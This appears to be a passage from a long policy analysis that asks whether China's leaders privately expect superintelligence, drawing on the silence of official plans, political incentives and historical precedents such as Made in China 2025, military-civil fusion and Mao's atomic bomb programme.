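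However, Xi expressed that view in speeches that anyone could have read in 2014. This suggests that the absence of "superintelligence" from a plan is weaker evidence about Xi's beliefs than its absence from his speeches. Wang adds that an analyst in 2014 could not have confidently identified the resistance, because the gap became clear only when the Party adopted the phrase. Analysts in 2026 likewise cannot tell whether the Party will adopt "superintelligence" later or whether nobody has proposed it.

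### What plans and opinions are for

According to its opening lines, as printed in Hubei Daily (2026), the five-year plan mainly sets out the state's strategic intentions, defines the government's priorities and guides the conduct of others in society. The "AI+" opinions are even more obviously instructions. The State Council addressed them to provincial governments and its own ministries, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, in charge of coordination.

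Such texts can be very unreliable as forecasts. Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University, in DigiChina's forum on the new plan, writes that Chinese plans for clean energy tend to "under promise, over deliver". China added about 950 gigawatts of solar power in the five years to 2025, which Wallace says far exceeded the previous plan.

The plan also lets officials respond to some new technologies without predicting where they will lead. It calls for "trigger-based regulation". Angela Huyue Zhang of the University of Southern California explains in the same forum that this means regulators let an innovation go ahead and step in quickly once concrete risks appear. This approach might be dangerous for a system that could escape human control, but it gives officials little reason to publish a forecast.

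In 2012 the Party newspaper Study Times criticised people who counted words in official documents, warning that readers might wrongly conclude that a subject with few mentions was unimportant. The warning concerned rare terms rather than missing ones, but it shows that even officials can misread an omission.

Zhao gives a historical reason for caution about bold claims. During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous campaign for rapid growth, People's Daily published an article called "With the Boldness of Man Comes the Yield of the Land". Zhao later visited a 105-year-old member of the group that produced it, who called such writing absurd and fanatical. Zhao wants official documents to be plain, with detailed data and concrete cases. Not all drafters share this preference, as the phrase "revolutionary leap" shows.

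Plans also contain some general forecasts that are not tied to a task. Xi told the Central Committee, for example, that the next five years would bring a notable rise in "uncertainties and unforeseen factors", without giving a date or number or assigning it to a ministry.

### Dates and unproven technologies

Leadership texts give dates and name technologies that might not work, so convention does not fully explain the absence of superintelligence.

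The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption (普及率) of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society". The figures are the same in the Chinese original and the English translation. The State Council does not explain what the percentages are percentages of, or how to tell whether the new stage has arrived.

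The National People's Congress' *China 15th Five Year Plan* (2026) names several technologies that engineers have yet to prove. It lists quantum technology, fusion energy and brain-computer interfaces among future sources of growth, and calls for a fault-tolerant, general-purpose quantum computer.

Senior Chinese officials do make public predictions about technology, at least about its economic value. Yang Jie (2025), in *聚变能纳入"十五五"发展蓝图*, a report for a Chinese financial newspaper, cites a forecast by Zheng Shanjie, the head of the planning agency, that fusion and the other future industries would within ten years amount to a second Chinese high-tech sector. Fusion isn't expected to power Chinese cities by 2030. Yang describes a conference in Chengdu where an older researcher asked a younger one when fusion would finally generate electricity, since people always said it was another 50 years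 away. The younger researcher hoped for the middle of the century.

Leaders can therefore name a technology that they do not expect to work for decades. This makes the absence of superintelligence somewhat more informative, because even leaders who expected it around 2050 could have listed it as a long-term aim. But they would have done so only if they wanted it. The state is trying to build fusion reactors, whereas leaders who thought superintelligence was possible might see it mainly as a danger.

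The plan also addresses a remote danger, calling for officials to assess and carry out a project to defend the Earth against nearby asteroids. Planners could in principle have treated superintelligence the same way and ordered a study of how to detect or prevent it.

### What might keep superintelligence out

Someone who attributes the omission to drafting conventions can reply that fusion and brain-computer interfaces have agreed definitions, government sponsors and budgets, while superintelligence has none of these.

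The lack of a definition is the least convincing part of this reply, because drafters sometimes find vagueness useful. "Intelligent society" is at least as vague as superintelligence, and the "AI+" opinions also mention the metaverse, a term companies have used for everything from virtual-reality games to a successor to the internet. The plan includes general AI even though Chinese specialists disagree about what it means.

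A better explanation is that an item in the plan needs a task and someone to carry it out. For fusion, the plan calls for work on the tritium fuel cycle, radiation tests of materials, high-performance lasers and superconducting magnets, and experiments with burning plasma. For brain-computer interfaces, it lists electrodes, chips, algorithms that decode brain signals, and a database of Chinese speech or text, with medical uses such as rehabilitation. Laboratories can start on all of this without knowing when or whether either technology as a whole will succeed.

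Another line in the plan supports this explanation. Under brain science, the planners call for researchers to "build" 类脑通用智能系统, which could mean either brain-inspired systems with general intelligence or brain-inspired intelligent systems for general use. If they meant the former, they assigned a version of human-like AI to an established research field and used a firmer verb than the "explore" in the clause on general AI. An ambitious aim seems easier to include when researchers already have a programme for it.

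No ministry is responsible for superintelligence, and no department would clearly gain by proposing the word in one of the hundreds of comments on a draft. Adding it to the plan would also change little of the work, because the plan already calls for more efficient training methods, new model architectures and systems for evaluating what models can do.

This explanation is incomplete because leaders can create sponsors. Xi headed the drafting group and could have told a ministry or an academy to study superintelligence. The lack of a sponsor explains why lower-level bodies did not put the idea forward, but not why leaders did not introduce it themselves.

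The drafting process explains silence better in some texts than in others. Even leaders who expected superintelligence within ten years would probably leave it out of five-year plans and State Council opinions. In the earlier calculation, a 0.9 chance of silence seems reasonable for these texts, so their silence would be almost no evidence of disbelief. Xi has more freedom in his speeches. He promoted equal weight for security years before the Central Committee agreed, and in July 2026 he applied "loss of control" to AI before state media had adopted it as a standard phrase. If he had reasons other than disbelief for not mentioning superintelligence, they were probably political rather than procedural.

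None of this shows whether the leaders hold the belief. A forecast would more likely appear in an internal study than in a plan. Under the plan, officials are to organise high-level forecasting of frontier technologies and draw up a national list of critical and emerging ones. They will have to form some view of where AI is heading, but they do not have to publish it.

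## What a leader would risk by predicting superintelligence

If Xi predicted superintelligence, provinces would borrow money to act on it and foreign governments would plan against it. Eddie Wu of Alibaba can make the same prediction without causing either. If these consequences are serious enough, even a leader who expects superintelligence might not say so publicly.

### Provinces that all build the same thing

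In July 2025 Xi complained to a conference on urban development that officials starting new projects always chose AI, computing power or new-energy vehicles. He asked whether every province should be developing these industries. People's Daily put the remark on its front page. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) linked it to worries about deflation at home and trade tensions abroad. In the text Qiushi (2026) later published, Xi also tells cities to build on their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

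Local officials could fairly have answered that they were doing what Beijing had asked. Analysts cited by Chinascope, a site that summarises Chinese news, trace the rush to the central government's calls for investment.

Something similar happened with humanoid robots. In November 2025 the state planning agency warned that more than 150 companies were making very similar machines and could crowd out real research, according to Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025). The Party had named the industry as one of six new drivers of growth only about a month earlier, too late to have created most of the companies. But in February Xi had given the founder of Unitree, a robot maker, a front-row seat at a meeting, which investors noticed.

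A forecast of superintelligence would probably set off a bigger rush among provinces to build data centres. This would scatter the chips, and training the largest models takes a great many chips in one place. Leaders who believed the forecast would therefore have a particular reason to avoid a rush, and might prefer to give quiet instructions to a few companies.

Despite the danger of overinvestment, Xi has made large claims about AI. In a speech to ministers in early 2026, he called it epoch-making. In the same speech he told them not to "blindly or recklessly rush in all at once" when developing new industries, as Tom's Hardware reported. He could attach a similar warning to a remark about superintelligence, though the provinces might ignore it.

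### Jobs, blame and the Great Leap Forward

If Xi repeated Wu's forecast that machines will eventually do almost all cognitive work, many people would take it to mean mass unemployment and expect the government to have a plan.

There is less evidence that this worry shapes what leaders say. In July 2026, Qiushi published a commentary that came close to the subject, *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology forever remain a human tool"), under the pen name Wen Ping. Wen Ping asks whether AI will reduce human labour to an "appendage" of data labelling and process optimisation. This is a fear about the quality of work, and the essay never mentions unemployment. That omission would fit a policy of not alarming workers, but it may just reflect the essay's main focus on human judgement and dignity.

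Blame is a more obvious risk. At the urban conference, Xi said officials should consider their debt as well as growth and new projects. They should not let people "pass the buck and leave problems to future generations", according to Engadget's *Xi Jinping warns against China's overinvestment in EVs and AI*, which cites the Financial Times. A provincial leader who borrowed heavily on a prediction that superintelligence was five years away would be open to blame if it failed to arrive.

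China also has a terrible precedent for bold forecasts. In 1957 Mao pledged that the country would overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. During the Great Leap Forward that followed, local officials competed to report impossible harvests, the state took grain based on the false figures, and tens of millions died in the famine. Critics still use the name "Great Leap Forward" for campaigns they consider inflated, as the science writer Fang Shimin did in the title of his post on Chinese AI.

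If Xi set a date for superintelligence, officials would have a motive to report progress whether or not there was any. But officials can also inflate adoption figures, and the "AI+" opinions still set targets for those, so the memory of the Great Leap Forward has evidently not deterred the leadership from setting targets with deadlines in general.

### A machine that outthinks the Party

The Party claims leadership over everything in China in its constitution, and it justifies its rule partly by claiming a scientific understanding of how societies develop. A machine that understood society better than the Party would be hard to reconcile with both claims.

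Wen Ping comes close to this problem when criticising people who believe that algorithms "can and should dominate commercial logic, social operation, and institutional design". Wen Ping blames this belief on a Western habit of measuring everything by efficiency, then draws on Marx's view that machines extend human powers and should not come to rule people. On this view, AI remains "materialized labor" however complex it becomes, which makes it a tool by definition, whatever its abilities.

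Wang Weiguang, a Marxist philosopher who sits on the standing committee of China's top political advisory body, concedes much more. In an essay translated by Cowhig, he writes that AI can "greatly surpass human thought" and replace it in a growing range of activities. He doubts that AI can ever replace human thought completely, because human thought keeps developing too. He also asserts that because humanity can create AI, humanity will surely be able to control it. This doesn't follow, since people also created financial systems and have failed to prevent crises in them, but it shows what a Party theorist feels he has to conclude.

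Other Marxists no longer treat AI as only a tool. Zhu Hongwei's *"Human-AI Collaboration" and the Transformation of Labor Forms* says large language models are turning AI into a "collaborative subject" that frees workers for creative tasks. So Xi could borrow Wang's wording and predict machines that far surpass human thought without breaking with doctrine, as long as he insisted that people would stay in control.

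The political implications would be harder to handle. In Marx's economics only human labour creates new value, and the Party calls itself the vanguard of the working class. An economy that hardly needed workers would raise the question of whom the Party represented. Xi himself told the Politburo in January 2024 that productive forces are the ultimate cause of all social change and political transformation, a remark included in his collection *因地制宜发展新质生产力* ("Develop new quality productive forces according to local conditions"). Taken literally, this means that a technology powerful enough to transform production would eventually transform politics too.

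Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that the Party worries most that AI could weaken its control of the political process. His evidence is the September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen warns that hostile forces are using generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply. He calls this a "direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security", according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026).

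The article supports Puel's account of the Party's priorities. It also shows that a minister can publicly describe AI as a threat to the political system, at least when he can blame an enemy. A superintelligence might threaten the Party without an enemy behind it, and the Ministry of State Security could not deal with that by catching spies. Chen would probably find that kind of threat much harder to admit.

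### Ding Xuexiang at Davos

If China declared a race to superintelligence, it would help Americans who want tighter controls on chip exports. They already use Chinese targets to make their case. ChinaTalk quotes OpenAI's claim that China is "determined to overtake us by 2030", which probably refers to the goal in the State Council's 2017 plan. A prediction of superintelligence from Xi would be far more useful to them than that goal.

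The controls bother Chinese leaders. In his July 2026 speech, Xi called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. In *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) reported this as a criticism of the United States for limiting access to technology. Chen made much the same complaint in September.

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who heads the Party's commission on science and technology, made the leadership's best-known attempt to reassure foreigners. He was answering a question about AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. Trump had taken office the day before, and a week before that the Biden administration had announced new worldwide limits on AI chip exports.

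The official English record of Ding's remarks is the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025). Ding compared AI policy to driving on an expressway, where nobody feels safe accelerating without knowing that the brakes work. He said that China "will not blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition". He also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people neglect.

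In Geopolitechs' translation, China will not "blindly follow trends", which could include the fashion for AGI. The official version sounds more like a comment on the United States. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) interprets Ding's unspoken message as "China is not the US".

In ChinaTalk's debate, the sceptic takes Ding's words to mean that the government does not think it is in a race, while the believer considers them only diplomacy.

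Xi's remarks at home give the sceptic some support. When Xi told provinces to stop rushing into AI, he had no obvious reason to be performing for Americans. But his complaint was about duplicated projects, and a government could stop those while still racing at the frontier. China plainly does compete, despite what Ding said. The believer can point out that Xi told the Politburo three months after Davos that China must win superiority in AI, and that Chen's article, in Cowhig's translation, calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers".

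Ding was probably describing a real preference for applications and regulation, in words chosen to reassure a foreign audience. In any case, he was talking about what China would do, not what he expected from the technology. An official who thought AGI was five years away, and that China could copy it quickly, could honestly have given the same answer. Ding also didn't play AI down, since he said it would bring "revolutionary transformation" rather than gradual development.

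Ding's answer also makes it less suspicious that China has never clearly denied expecting AGI, because he could deny that China was racing without mentioning AGI. Denying that China expected AGI might have reassured Washington a little more, but it could also have discouraged Chinese investors and would have looked foolish if AGI had then arrived.

The diplomatic risk of a forecast has probably fallen since then, because Chinese companies now alarm Washington on their own. In DigiChina's forum on the July 2026 conference, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, "sparked a firestorm among U.S. policymakers". A forecast from Xi would still make matters worse, but his silence now does less to keep Washington calm than it might have in 2023.

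### What speaking would gain

A Chinese leader might also see advantages in predicting superintelligence, since American companies have used such predictions to raise money and recruit researchers. But the leadership can already direct money and talent towards AI by calling it strategic. At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi asked for support through tax policy, government procurement and finance, and for AI education at every stage of schooling, according to CSET's translation of the readout. That same month he said AI was on the verge of explosive growth, a remark that Premier Li Qiang repeated at the 2025 World AI Conference, as Geopolitechs reported. This was a forecast of sorts, but Xi did not say what the technology would be able to do. Provinces were already investing eagerly, so a more dramatic prediction would have gained him little.

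Talk of danger could strengthen China's claim to lead on global governance. In his July 2026 speech, Xi celebrated the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum, Kendra Schaefer describes the organisation as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found such organisations have not been very successful, but thinks what this one offers is more attractive because many countries cannot afford the best American models.

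Those countries mostly want access to AI. Johanna Costigan argues in the same forum that China's promises of protection against exclusion from the AI economy matter more to them than to Washington. A warning about superintelligence might impress Western safety researchers, but it would appeal less to a government that wants training places and storm warnings. It might even put some governments off, since China would be promoting a technology while predicting that it could escape everyone's control.

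Leaders could also cite superintelligence to justify stricter controls on AI companies, but so far they have not needed to. ChinaTalk's sceptic recalls that Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then had to wait months for regulators to finish new rules and grant a licence. Chen cites present problems such as hacking, data leaks and rumours to support proposals for a national platform to supervise AI security and for new AI laws. After Xi's July speech, which did not mention superintelligence, Schaefer expected more testing of models before release and tighter limits on what companies could publish.

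### The risk to Xi and the risk to everyone else

Most Chinese officials would take a personal risk by predicting superintelligence before Xi did. Chen's article shows how a careful minister writes. He opens with a quotation from Xi and sets out eight aspects of Xi's statements on AI for officials to study before turning to the dangers. Puel observes that Chen uses all the conventions of official language and borrows phrases from Xi's July speech. An official in Chen's position who announced that machines would surpass people by 2035 would be adding a major judgement of his own to Xi's line. If Xi disagreed, the forecast could damage the official's career, and if it came true, he would gain little from having made it early.

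Ministers and provincial secretaries would probably stay silent about superintelligence whether they expected it or thought it absurd, so their silence is almost useless as evidence of what they believe.

Xi is in a different position because he sets the party line. In January 2024 he told the Politburo that he had put forward the concept of "new quality productive forces", his name for growth driven by advanced technology. He had introduced the phrase on provincial tours the previous year and then raised it at the annual economic conference. Nobody could punish him for introducing the term "superintelligence" in the same way.

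Xi would still have to deal with the results of predicting superintelligence. By early 2026 he was warning ministers not to rush blindly into new quality productive forces, which he had told them to develop. He also could not easily retract a forecast, because officials at every level would already have quoted it as settled truth. He could blame subordinates for carrying out his idea badly, as leaders often do, but he would be responsible for a wrong date himself.

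These risks give Xi good reason to be vague. But they deter him much less than they deter Chen, so Xi's silence is stronger evidence about his beliefs.

### Dates and dangers

Nearly all the risks of predicting superintelligence are greatest when the prediction includes a date. A date gives provinces a deadline to invest towards, Washington a reason to act sooner and critics something to check. It also adds almost no benefit beyond what the leadership could get by saying that AI is advancing rapidly. Even if Xi were convinced that superintelligence would arrive by 2032, he would be unwise to say so.

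The same risks are a much weaker reason to stay silent about AI's dangers, and Xi began to talk about those dangers in 2026. On 8 July he told a national science conference that AI's "double-edged sword" effect was becoming more and more evident. Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". On 17 July he spoke of loss of control in front of foreign guests. He evidently did not think admitting the danger would embarrass the Party too much, perhaps because he could present the Party as the one keeping AI under control.

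Xi could have gone further and warned that AI might one day far surpass people, without saying when. Such a warning would have given provinces nothing to build, and no deadline could have proved it wrong. By November, Qiushi had published an article that mentioned a threat to human survival, so the idea could be published.

Xi would still have taken a risk. He would have been describing a machine that is impossible according to Wen Ping's Marxism. He would also have had to decide what to do about Alibaba, which is openly pursuing superintelligence. If he had called superintelligence a danger to humanity, officials and Alibaba's investors would have wondered whether he wanted the company stopped.

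These reasons seem weaker than the reasons for avoiding a date. If Xi expected superintelligence, the chance that he would keep the date to himself is probably above 0.9. The chance that he would also avoid any undated warning about it may be nearer 0.6 or 0.7, though this is a guess. Using the earlier calculation, an analyst who started with a 20 percent probability that Xi expects superintelligence would lower it to between 13 and 15 percent, almost entirely because he has given no such warning.

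## Earlier cases in which official words and policy parted

Xi's incentives give only a rough idea of how likely he would be to keep quiet about superintelligence. One check is to look at several past cases in which outsiders eventually found out what Chinese leaders had been doing but had left out of their public texts.

### How "Made in China 2025" lost its name

The State Council published Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan for advanced manufacturing, in May 2015. One of its goals was for Chinese suppliers to hold 70 percent of the market for basic core components and materials in strategic industries by 2025. State media promoted the plan heavily. Eliot Chen, in *"Made in China 2025" Unmade?*, counted more than 1,400 Xinhua and People's Daily articles that mentioned it from 2015 to 2017.

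The US Trade Representative's March 2018 report, which effectively launched the trade war, referred to the plan 116 times. Tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods followed. Coverage in the two Chinese outlets nearly stopped on 17 May, and Eliot Chen found only about 40 articles over the next year. American newspapers took more than a month to notice. In late June, Reuters' *Facing US blowback, Beijing softens 'Made in China 2025' message* (2018) reported that three state media journalists had been told not to use the term, though two others said they had received no such instructions. A leaked propaganda directive then confirmed the ban. A Western diplomat told Reuters that Chinese officials were now describing the most controversial parts of the plan as proposals by academics, but "won't stop doing it."

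The diplomat was right. On 28 May, Xi gave a speech about keeping core technology in Chinese hands, the plan's main idea, without naming the plan. A central directive to local governments later that year also left out the name, but it made clear that China had not given up the policy, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing no longer requires local governments to work on 'Made in China 2025'*. Financial support also continued. Tax benefits for innovation grew by an average of 28.8 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, according to *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* (Boullenois, Black and Rosen, 2025).

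Foreigners who searched for the plan's name would have concluded that it had been abandoned, but mentions of "core technology" went up on average after the ban. The name began to return in May 2019, after another round of trade talks collapsed. Eliot Chen calls the ban a "concession in perception", which seems fair.

### Thousand Talents and military-civil fusion

The Thousand Talents Plan paid elite scientists to move to China. At first the government was open about it, and CSET has translated its official rules from 2011. In 2018, while American authorities were investigating scientists with ties to the plan, China stopped promoting it. Han Lifeng, the head of a recruitment agency, said in an article carried by BusinessDay that China no longer mentioned the plan's name "in documents or meetings".

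China revived the scheme two years later under another name, with typical signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Reuters (2023) uncovered this about three years after the revival, using more than 500 government documents and three people who knew about the scheme. Recruiting foreigners was never itself a secret. A 2020 notice that CSET translated invited Chinese employers to apply to three state programmes for foreign experts and circulated widely online.

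Military-civil fusion (军民融合) is a policy of getting civilian companies and laboratories to share technology with the armed forces. Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao, used the phrase in 2007. CSIS's *China's Evolving Conception of Civil-Military Collaboration* counts four mentions in the five-year plan that began in 2011 and ten in the next one. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and took charge of a new Party commission for it in 2017.

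Then American officials began to attack military-civil fusion in speeches and cite it in sanctions. "We made it radioactive," Liza Tobin, a former White House official, told The Wire China (2024). The term was missing from the 2020 government work report, as Ho noted in *Has China gone into stealth mode with its military-civil fusion plans?*, and it does not appear in the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021) or the 15th.

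Officials and companies hid the policy badly, so outsiders could tell that it had survived. The Wire China found at least 18 listed companies that had deleted the characters for "military-civil fusion", or replaced them with asterisks, in the name of a state fund that invested in the companies. Ryan Martinson, in *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026), describes a naval research laboratory in Qingdao that took the phrase out of its name and carried on. Guangdong province said nothing of substance about the policy in its five-year plan, but an appendix listed a separate plan for military-civil fusion, still unpublished, that the province intended to issue.

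Martinson goes too far in concluding that such omissions cast doubt on almost every authoritative Chinese document. By his own account, the Party's charter is the most authoritative document, and it still listed military-civil fusion as a strategy after its 2022 revision. The five-year plans also kept much of the policy's content. In *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Defense One, 2021), Alex Stone and P. W. Singer noticed that the Central Committee's recommendations for the 14th plan repeated Xi's long-term goal for the policy almost word for word. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang finds a whole section on civil-military coordination in the 15th plan, including faster "green channels" for bringing civilian technology into the military.

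The leadership mostly hid the policy's label, so a search for the four characters would have missed the policy, but a careful reading of the plans would have found it. Drafters could likewise describe machines that far surpass people without using either Chinese word for superintelligence, but the leadership texts up to July 2026 contain no known description of such machines.

### Mao's "paper tiger"

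Mao Zedong is the best-known example of a Chinese leader who belittled a technology his government later built. In August 1946 he told the American journalist Anna Louise Strong that the atomic bomb was a "paper tiger", which looked terrible but could not decide a war. On 15 January 1955, after hearing from a nuclear physicist and a geologist, he and other leaders decided that China should have its own bomb. China tested one in October 1964.

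Outsiders learned of the programme in stages. In May 1958 the foreign minister, Chen Yi, told German journalists that China would have nuclear weapons in the future. American satellites later photographed the test site, and the US government announced a couple of weeks before the test that one might happen soon. Details of the 1955 meeting emerged only in the 1980s, in Chinese memoirs and official histories.

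The gap of more than eight years between the remark and the decision makes the parallel very weak. In 1946 Mao led a rebel party that could not have built a bomb, so he had no programme to hide. He then won the civil war, fought the United States in Korea and faced American nuclear threats, any of which could have changed his mind.

Mao's statements after the decision are better evidence, because for several years he played down the bomb while his government was working on one. Less than two weeks after the January 1955 meeting, he told Finland's ambassador that the United States could not wipe out the Chinese nation with its small stack of atom bombs. In 1958 People's Daily published a collection of his remarks on paper tigers.

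Mao may have been sincere. In a 1956 speech to the Politburo, which the Party officially published only after his death, he said that China needed the bomb if it did not want others to bully it. A leader can consistently believe that a weapon cannot decide a war and that it is still dangerous not to have one. Likewise, Chinese leaders who say that AI is like electricity, or that nobody should race, could still decide that China must have whatever the Americans have.

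Mao's case differs from that of superintelligence in two important ways. The atomic bomb had already destroyed two cities, so he did not have to guess whether it would work. He also talked about it often, whereas today's Chinese leaders have neither praised nor dismissed superintelligence.

### Plans that came before the money

Made in China 2025 and military-civil fusion also show the opposite pattern, because the leadership announced both before most of the spending. State investment through government guidance funds, which put public money into favoured industries, grew more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020, according to Boullenois and colleagues. Military-civil fusion appeared ten times in the 2016 five-year plan, and the state set up the national investment fund for it in 2018. By 2024 the fund had invested in more than 150 companies.

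Foreigners who took these texts seriously anticipated much of China's policy. The US Chamber of Commerce translated the detailed targets behind Made in China 2025 in late 2015, and by 2017 three foreign organisations had published warnings about the plan. In its preface to Boullenois, Black and Caruso's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (2026), the Chamber writes that China carried out much of what it had outlined, and that the trouble other countries now face is not "the result of an intelligence gap". The Chamber has an interest in showing that its warnings were right, but the documents were public.

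The plan was a better guide to what the government would try than to what it would achieve. In 2025, China still depended heavily on foreign companies for the most advanced chips, commercial aircraft and many medicines.

This precedent is less useful for superintelligence because an industrial plan has to reach thousands of officials, banks and companies, whereas a programme that relied on three or four AI companies would not need a public plan.

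### Predicting policy from the front page

The economists Julian Chan and Weifeng Zhong have tested more systematically whether published words predict policy. *Reading China* (2018) introduced their Policy Change Index, which uses the front page of People's Daily to predict major policy shifts. They reasoned that the Party uses the newspaper to prepare the country for new policies, so the editors' priorities should change before the policies do.

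Chan and Zhong started with 1.9 million articles from 1946 to early 2019. For each quarter, they trained a neural network on the previous five years of the newspaper to guess whether an article had appeared on the front page, using its text and a few other details such as its length. They set aside a fifth of the articles from those five years to measure how well the network had learned the editors' habits. They then tried it on articles from the new quarter. If the editors' priorities had not changed, it should do about equally well on both. The index is the gap between the two scores:

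Policy Change Index = | F1 on the previous five years − F1 on the new quarter |

F1 measures accuracy by combining the share of the network's front-page guesses that were right with the share of real front-page articles it found. A simple percentage of correct guesses would be misleading because only 11.8 percent of the articles were on the front page, so a program that always guessed "inside page" would be right 88 percent of the time without having learned anything. If the network scored, say, 0.70 on the old articles and 0.55 on the new ones, the index would be 0.15.

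The index rose months before the Great Leap Forward in 1958 and the economic reforms of 1978. It also jumped in early 1993, and that November the government launched a broad programme of market reforms. Chan and Zhong cannot tell from the index alone what is about to change, so they read samples of the articles that the network got wrong. In early 2004, for example, the network predicted fewer front-page articles on support for the countryside and social safety nets than appeared. The government launched social policies along these lines in October 2005. The researchers report no major false alarms.

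The index's failures are more relevant to superintelligence. It did not predict the Cultural Revolution in 1966, which Mao began as a covert operation against his opponents. It also did not predict the 4 trillion yuan stimulus of 2008, because the leaders were reacting to a financial crisis they had not foreseen. Nor did it detect the crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests or the three-year pause in reform that followed. On 4 June 1989, People's Daily ran only one article about the suppression, just over a hundred words long.

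Two of these failures involved secrecy or a forbidden subject, but in 2008 the leaders had not planned the change beforehand. A sudden advance in AI could produce another case like 2008, in which the leaders change course within weeks and no earlier sign of the change appears in the newspaper.

The index's successes are also limited evidence, because Chan and Zhong tested it mainly on history they already knew. The network learned word meanings from articles published between 1946 and 2017, so even its predictions for the 1950s drew on some later information, as they acknowledge. The index has had at least one real test, which Zhong (2024) recalls in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*. In 2019 it suggested that China would make no substantial concessions in its trade talks with the United States, and the talks collapsed two weeks later. That result is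 encouraging, but it is only one forecast, and many people expected the same outcome without using a neural network.

In the articles behind that forecast, Chan and Zhong still found industrial policy among the front page's priorities in early 2019, months after the ban on the name Made in China 2025. Readers could therefore still infer the policy from the front page after the newspaper had stopped naming the plan.

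Newer research suggests that a new line on superintelligence would probably appear in a central text before provinces took it up. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) describes a classifier that compares pairs of Chinese policy directives to see whether one broadens, narrows or reverses the other. Among AI-related directives from 1980 to 2024, it found a change of direction in 9.7 percent of national pairs but only 1.6 percent of provincial ones, since provinces mostly continue and carry out existing policy. Under Xi, it counted 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals. The classifier only compares texts with each other, so it cannot detect a policy that was never published.

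### Names withdrawn and names never given

The Chinese leadership spoke publicly of Made in China 2025, Thousand Talents and military-civil fusion, then went quiet about each after American pressure. It has never named superintelligence as a goal, so the word's absence from its texts cannot be a withdrawal of this kind.

Because military-civil fusion had a public name, investigators knew which characters to search for, which commissions to look up and which fund to trace through shareholder reports. A programme that never had a public name would leave far fewer clues. So the fact that nobody has exposed a secret Chinese superintelligence project is weaker evidence against one than the quick exposure of the other three might suggest.

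The pattern of withdrawal also gives some evidence that the leaders did not see general AI as a sensitive programme. If they had, they might have dropped the term once Washington began to worry about AGI, as they had dropped "military-civil fusion". Instead they included general AI in the five-year plan of March 2026. However, they may have meant only multi-purpose software, or they may not have cared what the Americans thought.

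Chinese leaders could have learned a different lesson from 2018. The diplomat who spoke to Reuters that year said that some Chinese officials thought promoting Made in China 2025 so loudly had been a mistake. Leaders who agreed would keep their next great ambition quiet from the start. They clearly haven't done this for AI in general, since the "AI+" opinions of 2025 set public targets with dates, but they might have done it for superintelligence, the most alarming part of AI.

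China's naval build-up is a closer precedent, because the leadership never announced how large or fast it would be. In July 2013 Xi spoke to the Politburo about turning China into a "maritime power", and Xinhua published a summary that did not mention the navy. Then staff at Xiamen University put the full speech online by mistake. In it, Martinson reports, Xi called for China to "accelerate the pace of naval modernization".

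This case is the most useful for interpreting the AI texts, because it proves that editors have cut one of Xi's strategic aims from the published account of a Politburo meeting. They could have done the same to the readout of the April 2025 session on AI. But the leadership hid the pace of the naval build-up much better than its direction. In its 2015 defence white paper, the government openly told the armed forces to abandon the traditional idea that land matters more than sea, and anyone with satellite photographs could count the ships. The equivalent for AI would be a warning about superintelligence that didn't say when it might arrive, and no known leadership text up to July 2026 contains one.

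### How often silence has hidden something

In ten of these cases, leaders had formed a plan in advance. The table sorts those ten by whether leaders signalled the plan publicly early on. It omits the 1989 and 2008 cases, which were reactions to events.

| Type of plan | Signalled early | Kept quiet at first |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and technology | Great Leap Forward; reforms of 1978 and 1993; social policies of 2005; Thousand Talents; Made in China 2025 | None |
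| Military and power struggles | Military-civil fusion | Atomic bomb; Cultural Revolution; scale of the naval build-up |

The leaders kept quiet in three of the ten cases, and all three were among the four that concerned military power or a struggle within the Party. If the ten were a fair sample, silence would lower a 20 percent probability that leaders expect superintelligence to about 7 percent, by the earlier calculation. If the four were a fair sample, silence would lower it only to about 16 percent. Much therefore depends on whether the leaders see superintelligence as an industry or as a weapon. In their public texts they treat AI mainly as an industry, but leaders who expected superintelligence and agreed with Washington about its military value would have reason to keep quiet about it, as earlier leaders did about the bomb.

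These ten cases are not a fair sample. They are very few, several are debatable, and all are included because someone found out about them. Secrets the Party has kept are missing, so the true rate of concealment could be higher. But hundreds of ordinary plans that the government published and then carried out are missing too, because nobody writes an exposé about them. Including those would make concealment look much rarer, at least for economic policy.

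The cases also concern programmes, while the question about superintelligence is partly about belief. Outsiders can detect a programme from its spending, buildings and staff. If Xi has privately concluded that machines will surpass people by 2035 but has not yet acted on it, the only evidence may be what he has told other people.

Outsiders learned of these gaps between words and policy only after a delay. American newspapers took about six weeks to notice the ban on Made in China 2025, and reporters took about three years to expose the successor to Thousand Talents. The full story of the 1955 decision took around three decades to come out. If Chinese leaders came to expect superintelligence only in 2024 or 2025, outsiders might well not know yet.

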